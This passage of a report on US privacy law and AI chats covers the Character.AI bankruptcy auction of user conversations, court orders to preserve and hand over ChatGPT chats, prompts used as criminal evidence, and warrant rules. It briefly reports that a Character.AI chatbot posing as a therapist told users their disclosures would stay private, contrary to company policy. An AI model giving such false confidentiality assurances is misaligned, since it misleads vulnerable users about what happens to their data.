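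She could not sue OpenAI under the Act for misusing her chats, because it allows private lawsuits only over certain data breaches. Some Californians have instead sued under the state's 1967 wiretapping law, which provides for damages of $5,000 per violation. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), customers complained that Google's AI had listened to their calls to other companies. A federal judge let the case go ahead because Google was allegedly capable of using the calls for its own purposes.

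California also limits what an agent could find out about her from data brokers, companies that sell data on people they have no direct relationship with. A resident can now make a single request on a state website for every registered broker to delete her data. Since August 2026, brokers have had to check for new requests at least every 45 days and delete the data. These requests don't remove anything from the open web.

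Federal officials may try to override some state rules on AI. California Attorney General Rob Bonta and 23 other attorneys general opposed one such attempt by the Federal Communications Commission, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

### The Character.AI bankruptcy

Character.AI's bankruptcy is testing how well a privacy promise protects users when the company that made it runs out of money. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). On 12 October 2026 it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company sell its assets under court supervision. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) states that it wanted to sell or license all or nearly all of its assets. Disney had offered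 $20 million for a licence to some of the technology, without the app or its users' conversations, and the rest was open to other bidders.

Users had received conflicting assurances about those conversations. When consumer groups tested the platform, a chatbot posing as a therapist promised that "anything you share here stays just between you and me". The promise was not company policy, and a model playing a therapist tends to produce what therapists usually say. But someone who confided in it had little reason to check the written policy. That policy included the sentence "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", but also a business-transfer clause under which the company "may disclose certain information" when selling its assets.

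When a bankrupt company sells personal data, the legal protection depends on its privacy policy. If the policy in force on the day of filing prohibits transfers to unrelated companies, a sale that conflicts with it needs a review by a consumer privacy ombudsman and a judge's approval after a hearing. If the policy allows transfers, this safeguard does not apply, so a company that promised its users less has more freedom to sell their data. The Bankruptcy Code's definition of personally identifiable information starts with details such as a name or an email address. A chat that lacks such details is covered only if it is linked to them and disclosing it would lead to someone contacting or identifying the person. AI agents have made that outcome much more likely.

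The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, asked for an ombudsman on 27 October. Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026) quotes the Trustee's argument that the policy was ambiguous because it allowed the company to "disclose" personal data but did not mention selling them. The Trustee also noted that the company had updated the policy on 1 July, while it was apparently looking for a buyer. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that a version from August 2025 already had a clause on business transfers, so the update may not have changed much on this point.

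Character.AI replied that the law did not require an ombudsman because its policy permitted the sale. It said it was too short of money for a much longer process but might agree to an appointment. On 30 October, Judge Brendan Shannon strongly encouraged the company to consider an appointment but did not order one. The Trustee appointed Lucy Thomson as ombudsman on 18 November. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) cites North Carolina's attorney general as saying that the court had by then ordered a review of any sale of user data. The ombudsman advises the judge, who makes the decision.

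On 14 October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any buyer in the Character.ai sale, including effective age checks and no training on chats beyond what users had consented to (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*). Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of the nine in the standard contract that the company filed three weeks later.

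On 14 November Character.AI chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company incorporated the day before. The bidder offered $10 million in cash and would take on some of Character.AI's liabilities. Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's backer secret. It argued that disclosure could expose the backer's investment strategy to competitors (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). The judge accepted the opening bid only on condition that Character.AI name the backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

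By then 42 attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia, had objected. The planned auction included chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) lists the data that would be sold with each chat, including the user's profile, IP address and any risk score the company had given a flagged user. Some chats were about self-harm, eating disorders or sex. Under the proposed terms, the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honour requests to delete data, and could resell the data. The attorneys general asked the judge to reject these terms and to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale.

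Bonta called this kind of sale illegal under federal and California law. The California Consumer Privacy Act does not treat a transfer in bankruptcy as a sale if the buyer takes over the business and uses the data as the Act allows. But the buyer must honour users' existing opt-outs and notify people before using their data in ways that break earlier promises. His argument therefore seems stronger against the lack of conditions on the buyer than against the transfer itself.

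Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid of more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. That is about $1.50 per US account for the app, the brand, the models and the chats together. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai insisted that this was "not a sale of user data to a data buyer". It said the buyer would keep the platform running, and user data would move with it so people could still reach their characters and old chats. No accounts of users under 18, or data associated with those accounts, would be transferred. The judge was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, and Character.ai expected to complete it around the end of the month.

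The company has a point, because many users would presumably rather keep their chats than lose them when the platform closes. Excluding minors' accounts also meets one of the states' main demands, though the states believe the company has recorded some children as adults. The buyer would still receive about 19 million accounts, and those users' privacy would depend mainly on its commitment to "high safety and privacy standards", unless the judge adds binding conditions.

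Excluding children's chats also does not remove what the models have learned from them. Character.AI acknowledges in its documentation that it trains on users' interactions, and the buyer gets the models. Jones wants the court to pause the sale until somebody has checked the company's records of where its training data came from and what users had consented to. Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the privacy group EPIC, describes bankruptcy in the group's *AI Weekly* as a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge". That is somewhat too strong here, since the company had to name its buyer's backer and accept an ombudsman. But getting those concessions took the involvement of 42 attorneys general and the Justice Department, and a smaller bankruptcy might attract neither.

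Sometimes a buyer wants the data itself. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that Google offered the bankrupt Spirit Airlines $10 million for employees' personal data, which it wanted for training models. Sydney Saubestre, a policy analyst quoted in the article, thinks a failing company should at least need customers to opt in before it sells their data.

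### Chats as evidence in court

A court can also prevent a company that is still in business from keeping its promises about data. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 for training on its articles, and later argued that deleted chats might contain evidence of ChatGPT reproducing them. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would normally have deleted. The order covered deleted and temporary chats, but not those of Enterprise customers. OpenAI protested that this conflicted with its promise to delete such chats within 30 days. Its duty to keep new chats ended that September, but it had to keep those it had already saved.

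In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the newspaper's lawyers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. He thought the limited sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting access protected users well enough, and he noted that users had given their chats to OpenAI voluntarily.

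OpenAI held tens of billions of chats. If it had 20 billion, any one chat had a one in a thousand chance of being in the sample, and a user with 300 chats had roughly a one in four chance of having at least one included. Lawyers bound by a court order are unlikely to try to find out who wrote the chats. If the sample leaked, though, removing names would protect people much less than it used to.

A user's own prompts can also become evidence against them. Bradley Heppner, a defendant in a fraud case, used Claude to prepare documents about his defence, and in February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could use them. Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose chats to the authorities, so Heppner could not reasonably have expected confidentiality. Someone who asks an assistant for legal advice may therefore create a record that the other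 side can read. Storing less data protects users better in court than promising to delete it, because a company can't hand over a chat it never stored.

### Government access to chats

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches by the government but does not restrict private companies. Police usually need a judge's warrant to conduct a search. To decide whether something counts as a search, courts generally ask whether the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy. Under the third-party doctrine, people lose that expectation in information they voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine to bank records in 1976 and to dialed phone numbers in 1979.

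Taken literally, the doctrine would let police obtain every chat with an assistant without a warrant. But the Court limited it in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's location records from his phone company, and five of the nine justices decided that this required a warrant, because the records were so revealing and people can hardly avoid producing them. In 2010 a federal appeals court had reached a similar conclusion about the contents of stored emails.

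The teacher's chats about her insomnia and her sister are at least as revealing as her emails. But an email provider mostly carries messages to someone else, while an assistant's maker is the intended recipient of the chats and may train on them. The Supreme Court has not decided a case about chats with an AI. Rakoff's reasoning would count against her, though he was ruling on legal privilege, not on whether police need a warrant.

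The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts email and cloud storage companies from handing over their customers' messages. It predates AI assistants, and it is not clear that it covers them. In practice, OpenAI asks American police for a warrant before it discloses chat contents. In October 2025, Forbes reported on what it believed was the first known federal warrant asking OpenAI to identify a user from their prompts. Investigators already knew two of the prompts, because the suspect had mentioned them to an undercover agent.

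### Buying data instead

An agency that would need a warrant to compel disclosure of data may be able to buy the data without one. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator's office that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for commercially available data. Amodei complained about this gap when he refused the Department of Defense's terms. The FTC has restricted some sellers, including Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel, which it accused in December 2024 of unlawfully selling sensitive location data. But its order made exceptions for national security and law enforcement, so it restricted sales to private buyers more than sales to the government.

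The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have barred agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to get. The House of Representatives passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2025, Montana became the first state to adopt a similar rule for its own authorities.

Courts have more difficulty with a profile that an AI system assembles, because the government may have obtained every item in it lawfully. A federal appeals court's 2021 ruling on aerial photographs of Baltimore might serve as a precedent. The city's police had used aeroplanes to photograph most of the city by day, and each person appeared only as a dot. The court ruled, by eight votes to seven, that using these pictures was a search because weeks of them could reveal where people lived and went. A judge could apply the same reasoning to an AI agent that combines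 purchased location data, old forum posts and court records into an account of someone's life. But somebody would first have to bring a case, and a person whose profile never leads to a prosecution may not find out that it exists.
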